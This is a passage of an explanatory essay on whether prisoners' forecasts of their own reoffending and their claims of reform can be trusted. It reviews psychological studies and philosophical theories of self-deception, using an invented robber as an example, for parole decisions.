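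In *When pre-release optimism meets post-release reality*, Lindquist, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) divided 369 people leaving prisons and jails in six American states into realistic and unrealistic optimists and pessimists. Realistic optimists did better in some respects six and twelve months after release. A board could not reliably pick them out beforehand, because nobody can be sure how realistic a forecast was until the person has been out for a while. A board might instead ask prisoners what could go wrong. Haverkate and Wright found that women with any doubt about staying out were more likely to name employment as something that could bring them back to prison, but they did not find out whether those women fared any better.

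### Do forecasts add anything to the file?

The statistical risk tools used in criminal justice are a useful comparison for prisoners' own predictions, though they are also far from perfect. One way to score a tool is to take pairs of people, one who reoffended and one who did not, and measure how often it rated the reoffender as the higher risk. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. In *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, which covers 59,676 people in Sweden, a tool scored 0.69 for reoffending of any kind over two years.

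The 19 Dutch prisoners would score 0.78 on the same test, if ties count as half right. The group was too small and the follow-up too short to conclude that prisoners predict reoffending better than statisticians do. But Polaschek and Yesberg cite earlier research in which Walters found that, when offenders rate things that are related to reoffending, their answers predict it about as well as more objective methods do.

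A parole board already has the prisoner's record, so it needs to know whether his forecast adds anything. A burglar with thirty convictions who expects to return to prison may be basing that forecast only on his convictions. In Finland, prisoners' forecasts still predicted reoffending after the researchers adjusted for self-control, youth offending, family background and several other factors, though not adult convictions. The researchers called this result tentative. In New Zealand, every man already had a high official risk score, so it is less likely that the men's own ratings merely repeated the score. Prisoners do seem to know something about themselves that is not in their files, but these studies don't show how much.

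### Does measured change predict reoffending?

Prisons can test someone at the start and end of a programme, rather than rely on forecasts, and treat the difference as a measure of how far he has changed. Serin, Lloyd and colleagues looked for evidence that people who change more on such measures reoffend less, in *Does Intra-Individual Change Predict Offender Recidivism?* (2013). They found 378 studies that had measured change in offenders, but only 49 tests of whether the change predicted reoffending.

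Of the 49 tests, 26 found a statistically significant link, many more than chance would produce. But this gives little assurance to a board that has to rely on one particular test score. The links Serin and colleagues found ranged from almost nothing to very strong. Under the usual statistical assumptions, given one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the weakest would identify the reoffender about 52 percent of the time, and the strongest about 85 percent. Changes in antisocial attitudes, hostility, impulsivity, social support and substance misuse were among those that predicted reoffending.

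A change score is hard to interpret without the starting point. Suppose one man's score for hostile attitudes falls from 30 to 20 during a programme while another's falls from 12 to 8. The first man has changed more, but he is still more hostile and may well be more dangerous. A change score also combines the errors of two tests. A man who takes the first test in a bad mood and the second in a good one will seem to have improved.

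Polaschek and Yesberg were therefore surprised that a very crude measure worked. They gave each man two 25-centimetre lines. On one, he marked how much he had changed for the better during his sentence, and on the other, how much he had changed for the worse. The difference between the two marks predicted reconviction, but almost all of the predictive power came from the line for change for the worse. The odds of reconviction rose by about 6 percent for each centimetre of reported change for the worse.

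If that result holds up, boards have been focusing on the less useful half of prisoners' answers, the changes for the better. Forty-three percent of the men marked no change for the worse, which may be true of some but is hard to believe of so many after years in prison. Polaschek and Yesberg collected little detail about what had got worse, and they suggest that assessors start asking about it.

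### What if prisoners are saying what they think listeners want to hear?

Some of the excess optimism could be deliberate. A prisoner who privately thinks he has a 40 percent chance of reoffending may say 10 percent, and if most prisoners do this, their statements will be worse calibrated than their beliefs. Discrimination would stay about the same if everyone understated his risk by a similar amount, because the ranking would not change, but it would get worse if the riskiest prisoners understated theirs the most.

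Moderate dishonesty by all the prisoners would therefore make their forecasts too hopeful but still informative, as they were in these studies. Sincere over-optimism would have the same effect. The results alone don't show how much of each there was, but the way the researchers asked gives some indication.

The prisoners in Finland had little to gain by lying, because they were serving short sentences and the researchers kept their answers private. Many were frank. Sixty-four percent thought they would possibly or probably hit someone in anger, about half expected to use cannabis, and 27 percent thought they might commit a burglary. The Dutch prisoners could be just as open. Ab told the interviewer before his release that he would keep selling drugs on the side, and told her afterwards that he was doing so. Men like these seem unlikely to have been managing their image very carefully. But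 Doekhie and colleagues acknowledge that the hopeful men may have wanted to preserve a good impression when the same interviewer returned, which would make their forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Ab didn't need much insight into himself to predict that he would sell drugs, because he intended to. A man who expects to stay out of crime has a much harder prediction to make, because it depends on how he will handle offers and setbacks he hasn't met yet. Candour may also predict reoffending by itself. Someone who cheerfully tells a stranger that he will go on stealing perhaps cares less than most people about what others think of him, and he might be more likely to steal for that reason, regardless of how well he can predict his own behaviour.

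Prisoners have a much stronger reason to slant their answers at a parole hearing than in a research interview. If the Finnish men had needed a board's approval for release, those who foresaw all five kinds of offence would have had good reason to hide it. Suppose every man had claimed to foresee none. The share of "no offences" men who fell in the quickest quarter would then have risen from 14 percent to 25 percent, the same as for the whole sample. The board would have learned nothing from the answers, even though each man knew as much about himself as before.

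## Why do people overestimate how much they have changed?

People overestimate their own reform when they believe in a past change that never happened, or when they have changed but wrongly expect the change to last. Psychologists have found evidence of both errors, mostly among university students, dieters and internet volunteers. The main studies of how prisoners see themselves did not measure what the prisoners had been like before, or follow them after release. Prisoners' forecasts are usually over-optimistic. The research therefore suggests how sincere prisoners could come to make such forecasts, but not how often these errors are the cause.

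### Remembering a worse starting point

People judging how much they have changed usually have only their memory of what they were like before. Michael Conway and Michael Ross tested this kind of memory in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). Students who wanted to study better rated their own study skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a three-week course or a waiting list. Afterwards, both groups tried to recall their original ratings. The waiting-list students showed no consistent error, but those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had. The course students also expected better exam results than the waiting-list students, but their grades were no better. Months later, they remembered those grades as higher than they were.

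Suppose Owen Rudd, the invented robber, rates his concern for other people at 6 out of 10 on the first day of his course about victims. On the last day he rates it at 6 again, but he remembers starting at 4.

| | First day | Last day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What he said at the time** | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **What he remembers at the end** | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Rudd feels he has gained two points, although he rates himself no higher than he ever did. An assessor listening for boasts about his present character would not hear any. This is the first error, believing in a past change that did not happen.

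But a lower starting point can also be a correction. Perhaps Rudd's first rating was mistaken because he only learned on the course how little he had thought about his victims. People who evaluate training call this a *response shift*, and some have found that people's later ratings of their starting points match objective tests better than their original ratings do. If Rudd really was a 4 when he arrived, he made two points of real progress.

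Conway and Ross asked students to recall how they had rated their skills at the start, not to rate those skills again, so the students probably weren't just correcting themselves. A student who realised he used to study badly could still have remembered giving himself a 6. The unchanged grades are also evidence against real progress, though a short course might improve someone's studying without affecting that term's exams.

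Results from other groups are mixed. In *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, patients who had hernias repaired or gallbladders removed seemed to improve more when researchers measured change from remembered symptoms rather than from ratings made before the operation. Medical students showed the opposite error in *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning*. Their remembered starting points differed from their original ratings on 23 of 35 skills, and on 22 of those they remembered being better than they had first reported. They still thought they had improved on all 35.

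The way people are asked also affects how much change they report. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) compared several survey designs and got the most biased measures of a programme's effect when a single questionnaire put "then" and "now" side by side. Parole board members tend to pair the questions in the same way, asking a prisoner what he was like at the time of the crime and what he is like today.

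Memory can also hide a real change. *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how people work out their past attitudes from how they feel now. In one of Ross's experiments, students remembered their past behavior in a way that fit their new opinion. Those who had read that frequent toothbrushing was harmful remembered brushing less often in the previous two weeks than those who had read that it was good for them.

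Ross explained both results by proposing that people work backwards from the present, using their ideas about how much they are likely to have changed. After a self-improvement course, people expect to have improved, so they remember themselves as worse than they were. When they have no reason to expect a change, they assume they were always much the same. This might partly explain why some of the Boston men who gave up crime through marriage and work did not notice that they were doing it. A prisoner who has just finished three courses has good reason to expect a change, and so may overestimate it.

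### Running down the past self

Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, proposed that people keep a good opinion of themselves partly by criticising their past selves, especially those that feel distant. Someone who thinks he was lazy and naive two years ago, for example, can see his fairly ordinary present self as an achievement.

Lawson's *Change Over Time* describes a test in which students rated themselves on 12 characteristics, both as they were now and as they had been about two months earlier, at the beginning of term. The instructions told some students to think "all the way back" to that time and told others to think of it as the recent past. The first group thought they had improved since then, while the second saw little change, although the date was the same for both.

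In another of the six studies, Wilson and Ross compared what people remembered with ratings from the earlier date. People saw improvement in hindsight even when those ratings showed none. They also saw more improvement in themselves than in acquaintances or siblings over the same period, which a general belief that people improve with age would not explain. This tendency to see improvement produces the first error, as a revised memory does.

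A prisoner's crime may feel especially distant because he has since been through an arrest, a trial and several years in prison. But some later experiments suggest that the effect occurs mainly in people who believe that character can change, though the differences were small. Anyone who tells a parole board that he has reformed presumably believes that character can change.

Lawson tried to repeat the finding with 80 students, who looked back three and a half months. Overall, they did not rate their past selves worse than their present selves, though they did so slightly on the positive traits. Their average present rating was 6.80 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.52 for a past that the instructions made to seem recent and 6.75 for one that seemed distant. Wilson and Ross's theory predicts the opposite order for the two past ratings, with the distant past rated lower. This was a small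 college project, so it isn't strong evidence against the original finding.

A newer and much larger set of experiments found no sign of a wish to look good. In *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024) report six experiments with 1,796 people. They argue that good traits are common, while bad ones are rarer but more varied, so what a person shares with his earlier self is likely to be good and what differs is more likely to be bad. Someone who tries to say how he has changed looks for differences, so he tends to think of faults he used to have. If this is right, a parole board that asks a prisoner how he has changed could produce some of the improvement he reports. His belief that he has improved could still be wrong, but vanity would not be the cause, which affects whether it counts as self-deception.

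Whether people think they have improved also depends on their age. *Distinguishing Positive and Negative Self-Evaluations in Age Differences in Possible Selves* compared 82 high-school students with 60 older people. The students thought they were better now than ten years earlier, while the older people thought they had been better in the past. Most people leaving prison are between those ages, so neither result applies to them directly.

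### How prisoners compare themselves

Prisoners rate their own characters highly even when they have nothing obvious to gain by doing so. Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, asked prisoners to compare themselves with other people on nine good traits, such as honesty, kindness and self-control. Jarrett (2014), in *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*, reports that 85 prisoners in south-east England filled in the questionnaires anonymously. They were aged 18 to 34, and most were in prison for violence or robbery. They rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine traits, and above the average member of the public on every trait except being law-abiding, on which they rated themselves about average.

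People outside prison also overrate themselves. Scientific American describes a study in which Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked people to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits. People were least rational about moral traits such as honesty and sincerity, which are the traits a prisoner usually means when he says he has reformed.

The prisoners in Sedikides's survey were rating their present selves, so the survey does not show that they believed in a change that never happened. Some may have thought they had always been honest. But a man who admits to a robbery and considers himself more honest than the public can easily reconcile the two by believing that he used to be different. *Problem with Self-perception* (2018), the Colorado Division of Probation Services' summary of the survey for probation staff, advises asking more questions when someone on probation says that he is "average"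 or "ok" at something.

Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, asked about change directly. They surveyed 85 men in two British prisons, mostly there for sexual offences, and 67 men living in the same area. Each man thought of his worst trait, such as anger or a need for control, and rated himself on it compared with other people and with himself at other times, from −5 (much worse) to +5 (much better).

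On average, the prisoners said they were 1.72 points better than when they committed the crime. They expected to improve by another 2.14 points in five years, whereas the men outside expected to improve by 0.88. The prisoners also rated themselves less likely to reoffend than the typical prisoner (1.49 versus 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 7). However, one of the three questions behind this measure asked whether the man would commit the crime again if he could go back in time, so it is only partly a forecast.

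Some of the improvement may well be real. Nobody had measured these men at the time of their crimes, and their average age was 43, so many had probably had years to change. The ratings are also rather rough. Twenty-six of the 85 prisoners did not name a worst trait, but 81 rated their improvement on it, so at least 22 rated a trait they had not written down. The more narcissistic prisoners, who might be expected to flatter themselves the most, reported less improvement since the crime.

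The prisoners who thought they had improved more since the crime also expected to improve more in future (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match). Part of this correlation probably comes from men who give high ratings to everything. But if a man misjudges his past progress and relies on it to predict how he will do after release, he will misjudge that too.

### Resolving to change

Someone who decides to give up drinking may feel better before getting through a single difficult evening. Janet Polivy and Peter Herman started from this observation in *If at First You Don't Succeed* (2002), where they described what they called the *false hope syndrome*. They wanted to explain why people keep attempting changes they have repeatedly failed to make.

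In their account, making a resolution is rewarding because it makes people feel hopeful and in control before they have to do anything hard. People expect the change to be larger, quicker and easier than it will be, and to improve the rest of their lives as well. When they fail, they blame something they could fix, such as the wrong diet or too little effort, so they have no reason to doubt that they can change. The next resolution then brings the good feeling back.

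This mainly causes the second error, expecting a present change to last. It can also cause the first, if a person treats the feeling of having decided as evidence that he has changed.

Much of Polivy and Herman's evidence came from dieting. In *What Is a Reasonable Weight Loss?* (1997), Foster, Wadden and colleagues asked 60 obese women about their hopes before treatment. On average, the women wanted to lose 32 percent of their body weight and said that losing 17 kilograms would be disappointing. After 48 weeks, they had lost an average of about 16 kilograms, roughly half of what they had hoped for. Nearly half had not even reached the weight they had said would disappoint them.

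Losing 16 kilograms is a large change, but many of these women would have counted it as a failure. The Sheffield offenders were in a similar position, since most were reconvicted despite offending much less. Polivy and Herman worried that unrealistic hopes would lead people to give up on partial success, but the evidence for that is weaker. *Myths, Presumptions, and Facts about Obesity* (2013), a review by Casazza, Fontaine and colleagues, found no consistent link between ambitious goals and losing less weight.

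Resolutions sometimes work. In *Auld Lang Syne* (2002), Norcross, Mrykalo and Blagys telephoned 159 people who had made New Year's resolutions and 123 who wanted to change something but had not resolved to do it. After six months, 46 percent of the first group said they had kept to the change, compared with 4 percent of the second. The people who made resolutions were probably readier to change in the first place, and the study relied on what people reported. Even by their own account, more than half of those who made resolutions had failed within six months.

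None of these studies involved offenders, but it is easy to imagine the same pattern in prison. Rudd might decide in his cell to stay sober and feel changed by the evening. After his second conviction, he could tell himself that he would have been fine if he had kept the warehouse job. That might be true, which is partly why the explanation is hard to give up. Bart, the Dutch prisoner who stood by his hopeful forecast even after going back to prison, may have reasoned similarly.

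### Expecting to stay the same

People may also expect a change to last because they can't easily imagine becoming someone else. *The End of History Illusion* (Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, 2013) reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, many of them recruited through a television programme's website.

In the personality study, everyone described themselves as they were now. Some also described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers then compared, for example, the changes that 28-year-olds predicted with the changes that 38-year-olds remembered, since both cover the years from 28 to 38. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The researchers found the same pattern for values, such as the importance of success or security, and for favourite foods, music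 and friends.

The researchers also asked people how much they would pay for a concert. One group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another would pay only $80 for a concert now by the band they had liked best ten years before.

This is evidence for the second error, but the method has weaknesses. The 28-year-olds and the 38-year-olds were different people from different generations. The gap could also come from errors in the memories rather than the predictions. If people criticize their past selves too harshly, as Wilson and Ross believed, the 38-year-olds may have remembered more change than had occurred, and the 28-year-olds' predictions may have been about right.

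Quoidbach and colleagues tried to deal with this by using an American study that had measured people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were close in size to the remembered ones, which suggests that the predictions were wrong. But people answer questionnaires a little differently each time, even if they have not changed. A woman who rates her friendliness 5 one year and 6 ten years later may have been in a better mood the second time. When researchers count every difference as change, whether up or down, this noise makes the actual change look larger than it was.

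Predicting no change can also be a sensible guess. Someone who thinks he is as likely to become more outgoing as less outgoing may do best to predict that he will stay the same, even though he expects to change. The concert result is harder to explain this way, because people who knew that their tastes might change in either direction should still have been reluctant to pay so much for a ticket ten years ahead.

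Later research has also found a gap between remembered and predicted change, but its size varies between countries. In *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (2022), Haas and Omura found a larger gap among Americans than among Japanese people. The Americans also saw their past selves more negatively and as more different from their present selves. So at least some of the difference between the two countries probably comes from how people remember the past.

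If people do underestimate how much they will change, a prisoner could be right about his present values and still be too sure that he will have them in ten years. People who expect to go on offending would make the same mistake. Pascal, one of the Dutch prisoners, wrongly expected to go on offending.

But most relapses that worry a parole board happen much sooner than ten years after release. Rudd robbed a shop in his ninth month out, and it seems more likely that he misjudged how he would handle temptation than that his values gradually changed. The illusion also does not seem to explain any overconfidence among the prisoners Taylor and colleagues surveyed, who expected to improve at least as much in the next five years as they thought they had since the crime. The survey was not a strict test of the illusion, though, because it covered only one trait and did not fix how long ago the crime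 was.

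## Is a mistaken belief in one's own reform self-deception?

A prisoner who wrongly believes that he has reformed may be deceiving himself, or he may just be mistaken. On most theories, it is self-deception only if his wishes helped to produce the belief, but the theories disagree about what else is required. On one view, he must have intentionally made himself believe it and must still be partly aware of the truth. On another, it is enough that hope distorted the way he handled the evidence. A third view is that people deceive themselves in order to be more persuasive, which would make self-deception likely at a parole hearing.

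Applying these views to Owen Rudd, the invented robber, requires a little more of his history. Suppose he gave up drink twice before his arrest. Both times, he later lost his job, started drinking again and went back to robbing people. He remembers this, but when he speaks to the parole board he still believes that he will never rob anyone again.

### Hiding the truth from oneself

Deceiving another person usually means getting them to believe something you know to be false. If self-deception works the same way, it looks impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* gives two reasons. You would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and you would have to trick yourself while knowing exactly what you were doing.

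The philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) tried to show in *Problems of Rationality* how people manage something close to this. In his main example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and his instructor has discouraged him. Carlos knows that his evidence, taken together, points to another failure. This thought is painful, so he has a motive to get rid of it. He dwells on his charm and on knowing the examiner, and ends up believing he will pass.

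Davidson holds that a self-deceiver thinks his evidence supports some claim, and that this thought moves him to act with the intention of coming to believe the opposite. The act may be as slight as turning his attention away. The unwelcome thought then persists and keeps causing the new belief. In the most extreme case, he believes two contradictory things at once. A man can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not, as long as he never joins the two into "I am bald and not bald", which nobody can believe.

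The mind must have some boundary that keeps such beliefs apart. Carlos normally accepts whatever *all* his evidence best supports, but here he shuts that rule behind the boundary. His wish to avoid pain causes him to do this, but the wish is not evidence that he can drive.

On this account, Rudd realises one night in his cell that his two failed attempts at reform make a third failure likely, and he can't bear the thought. He stops thinking about those attempts, rereads his course certificate and his daughter's letters, and comes to believe that he has finished with robbery. But he still thinks the evidence points the other way, so he has to keep avoiding it. If a board member asked about the earlier attempts, he would probably change the subject or get angry.

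The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* notes that a divided mind need not contain separate agents, so this account doesn't require two people in Rudd's head, one lying to the other. Davidson adds that the divided parts overlap heavily, since Carlos needs the same knowledge of driving tests in both, and that nobody could find the boundary between them by looking inward. The boundary is a device for describing inconsistency. This makes it hard to test, because the main evidence for it is the inconsistency it is supposed to explain.

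David Pears, another philosopher, thought the self-deceiver must forget or hide from himself how he came by his belief. Davidson replied that someone who succeeded would have consistent beliefs, so it would be unclear when he was being irrational. He also thought that most people can't forget for long, because they keep encountering reminders. Prisoners may be an exception, since they have few reminders of what it is like to lose a job and have a pub nearby. Over five years, Rudd could go from pushing the thought away to forgetting it.

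### Bias without a plan

Alfred Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that it was a mistake to model self-deception on lying to other people. He gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive himself into a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. His motives bias the way he treats the relevant evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, in a normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
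4. The evidence he has at the time supports the opposite belief more strongly.

These conditions don't require him to intend anything or to have ever known the truth. The last condition isn't always necessary, because a biased search may leave someone with evidence that actually favours the wrong answer.

People can misread unwelcome evidence as harmless, or even as encouraging. In one of Mele's examples, Sid is fond of his classmate Roz. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. Rudd might similarly tell himself that his earlier attempts didn't count because he wasn't serious then, or that they taught him what to watch for. People also focus on the evidence they like and look for more of it.

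A wish can lead people to deceive themselves without any plan to do so, because it can act through ordinary flaws in their thinking. People give too much weight to vivid information and to whatever comes easily to mind. For instance, they tend to think that far more English words begin with "r" than have it as the third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. They also look harder for evidence that confirms an idea than for evidence against it. People can make the "r" mistake without wanting it to be true, but a hope can bring these flaws into play by making some facts more vivid than others or by affecting which idea a person tests.

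Mele's best evidence is an experiment in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while men who consumed a lot were, if anything, slightly more convinced than other men. When the article described only a modest danger, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. So the threat seems to have affected what the women believed, and there is no sign that the sceptical ones first accepted the article and then talked themselves out of it.

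Other psychologists think they have found the hidden true belief. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, and some who denied that a voice was their own still had the skin response that people usually have when they recognise their own voice. Mele replies that skin can react without any belief, and that another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

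George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could stand. They then told some that a healthy heart goes with a higher tolerance for the cold, and others that it goes with a lower one. On a second try, people's times tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied having tried to shift them. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of those who denied it unconsciously knew they had tried. Mele thinks that wanting a good result and knowing what would count as one is enough to explain their behaviour. His explanation assumes less, though the experiment can't rule out theirs. Either way, people altered their behaviour to get good news about themselves and then denied it, apparently sincerely. A prisoner who behaves well for the sake of a hearing could likewise sincerely deny that this was the reason.

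*When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele, 2012) also draws on a theory that people demand less evidence for a belief when being wrong about it would harm them less. Rudd would lose his hope at once if he wrongly concluded that he hadn't changed, whereas wrongly concluding that he had would harm him much later, along with the person behind the shop counter. He is therefore likely to need little evidence to believe he has reformed.

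Several philosophers object that a self-deceiver must feel some tension, such as a nagging doubt. Dion Scott-Kakures adds that a hungry cat can mistake a noise for the sound of its dinner, yet nobody would call the cat self-deceived. Mele is willing to add conditions that exclude such cases. The person would have to think there was a significant chance that he was wrong, and reach his belief by reflecting on it while misunderstanding what was steering his reflection. But Mele doesn't think tension is necessary, so Rudd could be self-deceived even if he felt none.

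*Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments* (1997), a published comment on the 1997 article, makes the more practical objection that nobody can be certain in a real case that all the conditions hold, so calling someone self-deceived involves large inferences and, ultimately, a moral judgement. This is a serious problem for a parole board, partly because the first condition requires the belief to be false. Another prisoner might reason exactly as Rudd did, keep his warehouse job and never rob anyone again. His belief would be true, so he would not count as self-deceived about it, but nobody at the hearing could tell the two men apart.

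### Convincing oneself to convince others

Liars can give themselves away by looking nervous or losing track of their story. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes his own falsehood shows fewer of these signs. He also doesn't have to keep two versions straight, and others may punish him less if they find out that what he said was false. He may still hold the truth in unconscious memories or attitudes, but not necessarily as a second belief like Carlos's.

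Rudd has a lot to gain by being convincing. He rehearses his story for the course tutor, the prison psychologist and his cellmate, and each time he leaves out his earlier attempts to stay sober. By the time of the hearing, he believes the story without them. Another prisoner, under the same pressure, knows he hasn't changed and lies about it. Rudd's belief in his own story gives him an advantage over this prisoner, and the advantage grows as the board gets better at detecting lies.

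Rudd doesn't have to be thinking about the board for this to happen. The theory explains why people have the tendency, so the tendency could also affect a man alone in his cell with nobody to persuade.

The researchers who proposed the theory later tested part of it with a colleague, in an experiment described in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. They offered people money to write persuasively about a man after watching videos of him. Those who had to make him sound likeable stopped watching sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They also came to like him more, and readers found their essays more convincing. The article also describes a study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over two years, although they performed no better. Boys who overrated their intelligence did not gain popularity.

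The experiment shows that wanting to persuade others can change a person's own opinion, at least of a stranger. No one has shown that it changes a prisoner's opinion of his own character in the same way or as strongly.

Some commentators pointed out in 2011 that most of the original evidence that self-deception helps people deceive others concerned individuals on their own, not people trying to fool each other. Self-deception might exist simply because it makes people feel better. Strangers in laboratory experiments also detect lies only slightly better than chance, which is a problem for the theory because a liar who will rarely be caught has little need to fool himself. Its defenders answer that people detect lies better in ordinary life, where they know the speaker and can ask questions. Parole boards have some of these advantages. In *Reflections on self-deception*, their reply to the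 commentators, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) addressed ten major questions and saw no need for large changes to the theory.

If they are right, sincerity is less clearly an excuse. Davidson discusses a newspaper columnist's claim that President Reagan had lied to himself about trading arms for hostages with Iran. If Reagan did this so that he could later deny the deal in good faith, he was using his future self to deceive others, and Davidson saw hardly any excuse in that. But Davidson doubted that anyone can literally lie to himself, because a liar has to hide his intention from the listener. A prisoner who gradually comes to believe his own story, without planning to, is much easier to forgive.

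### Mistakes without a motive

Mele (2006) points out in *Self-Deception and Delusions* that a false belief is not enough for self-deception, even when no one else has deceived the person. Otherwise, every ordinary mistake would count. Davidson gives the example of taking his guide in a Kenyan national park for a man, despite the guide's high voice, skirt and the name Helen. He called his assumption stereotyped and stupid, but that alone did not make it self-deception. He would also have had to consider that the guide might be a woman and reject the idea against the evidence.

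Rudd might make this kind of mistake about his sobriety if it has never occurred to him that the prison had very little alcohol. He may remember his old self as worse than it was because he expects courses to change people, or he may name old faults only because the board asked what was different about him. These errors could make him too hopeful even if he had no wish to think well of himself.

Rudd might also have judged his evidence correctly and been unlucky. Most people released after sentences of a year or more get through their first year. If he had never tried and failed to stay sober, and nothing else in his file was worse than average, he would have been right to think that he probably would too.

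### The mistaken convert

Ministers had to judge sincere but doubtful claims of reform long before parole boards did. During the religious revivals in New England in the 1730s and 1740s, many people felt an overwhelming change of heart, and some of them soon went back to their old lives. Jonathan Edwards's *Religious Affections, Part 3* (1746) set out twelve signs of genuine religious feeling. Edwards left out intensity because he thought very strong feelings proved nothing either way. He gave the most weight to the twelfth sign, conduct. In his view, a real convert follows Christian rules in every part of life, makes this his main business, and keeps it up until he dies.

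Edwards reasoned that people's preferences are best judged by what they choose when they are free to follow their own inclinations. By that standard, Rudd's five months at the warehouse are somewhat better evidence of his values than his good behaviour in prison, which counts for little. Edwards also wrote that conduct is far better evidence than the "fairest and brightest" story of a conversion. The Massachusetts interviews with released lifers suggest something similar about redemption stories.

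Edwards thought that people should judge themselves by their conduct too, but that they can observe more of it than others can, because they see the effort of will that directs an act as well as the outward act. Rudd would know whether he walked past the pub easily or only just managed it.

This test takes a lifetime to complete, but a board has to decide now. Affinity (2023), a British evangelical network, notes that Edwards did not regard his signs as a complete test and warned against final verdicts on other people's souls. He still expected people to look for evidence.

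Immanuel Kant, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), was sceptical about what people can learn by examining themselves. He thought that becoming good requires changing one's most basic principle, which settles whether duty or self-interest comes first. Nobody can observe this principle directly, even in himself. If someone's conduct has improved steadily over a long time, he may infer that the principle has changed, but this is a conjecture. Kant also thought that people are especially easy to deceive about anything that supports a good opinion of themselves.

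Kant described people who have a clear conscience only because they have been lucky. They never ask whether they would have committed the same wrongs as others if their temperament, upbringing and circumstances had not kept them away from temptation. This could apply to anyone who behaves well in prison.

Even a lifetime of good conduct can't settle whether someone's values have changed, since he may obey the law for fear of getting caught, as the Dutch ex-prisoner Casper seems to have done. Kant would agree. On his view, anyone who claims to be certain that his values have changed claims too much, whether or not he has deceived himself. A board mostly wants to know what Rudd will do, so it could accept this uncertainty more easily than Rudd could.

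### Can a questionnaire tell the difference?

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided overly favourable self-descriptions into two kinds. *Impression management* is presenting oneself too favourably to an audience, usually on purpose. *Self-deceptive enhancement* is believing one's own inflated description.

His questionnaire is meant to separate self-deception from impression management by using different items for each. The impression management items cover behaviour that people know about and might want to hide, such as swearing, dropping litter or taking things that don't belong to them. The self-deception items cover confidence in one's own mind, such as never regretting a decision. Usually only extreme answers count towards the score, since hardly anyone is always right or never rude. Impression management scores rise more than self-deception scores when people have to answer in public,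 which suggests that the impression management items pick up some deliberate presentation.

Mills and Kroner (2005) write in *An Investigation Into the Relationship Between Socially Desirable Responding and Offender Self-Report* that offenders with high impression management scores report fewer antisocial attitudes and less antisocial history, and that objective ratings also put them at lower risk. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect if high scorers were hiding how dangerous they are. Other research has found that offenders who give more socially desirable answers tend to reoffend less.

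Some of these prisoners may be telling the truth. A man who never drops litter or takes other people's things gets a high score for saying so. Or people who care what others think of them may find it easier to stay out of trouble. Either way, a board that treated high scorers as fakes could be penalizing some of the safer prisoners.

*Predictive Validity Despite Social Desirability* (Mills, Loza and Kroner, 2003) tested the common belief that offenders' questionnaires predict reoffending badly because offenders make themselves look good, and found the self-reports more robust than this belief implies. *Socially desirable responding and the measurement of violent and criminal risk* (Kroner, Mills and Morgan, 2006) followed 76 men serving two to six years and also found that making themselves look good did not make their self-reports worse predictors. With so few men, the study could easily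 have missed a moderate effect. Palo Alto University's *Self-Reported anti-social attitudes may not be a valid indicator of risk*, which summarises research on offenders who completed an attitude questionnaire before and after treatment, raises some doubt about self-reported attitudes in general.

These studies help us decide whether to use prisoners' answers at all, but they can't identify a man who is sincerely wrong about his own reform. The self-deception scale measures a general habit of overconfidence, and Rudd could be modest about his memory and judgement yet badly wrong about his attitude to robbery. The scale also doesn't show whether a confident answer is false or whether a wish produced it, so a high score doesn't establish self-deception under any of the theories.

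### What "feigned or genuine?" leaves out

A board that asks only whether Rudd's reform is feigned or genuine will probably call it genuine, because he believes what he says. But if Davidson is right, another part of Rudd's mind knows what his evidence supports, and patient questions about his two earlier attempts might bring that knowledge out. Admitting this would not mean he had lied, because he believed his first answer too.

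If Mele is right, Rudd may have no hidden doubt to admit, and pressing him to be honest would be a waste of time. He looks just like a man who weighed the same facts fairly, so the board needs a way to find out how he weighed them. It could describe another prisoner with the same record and ask Rudd to predict how that prisoner will do. If Rudd is much more pessimistic about the other prisoner than about himself, hope may be affecting his judgement of himself.

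On von Hippel and Trivers's view, the same pressure produced both men's reforms, and calling one feigned and the other genuine obscures this. Giving more credit for sincerity would add to that pressure. The board might learn more from what Rudd wrote or said when nothing depended on it, such as his letters to his daughter in the first year.

But if Rudd has made an honest mistake, he has no reason to resist correction. If someone showed him how often men who were sober in prison start drinking again after release, he might revise his forecast immediately.

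## Why does a real change of mind fail after release?

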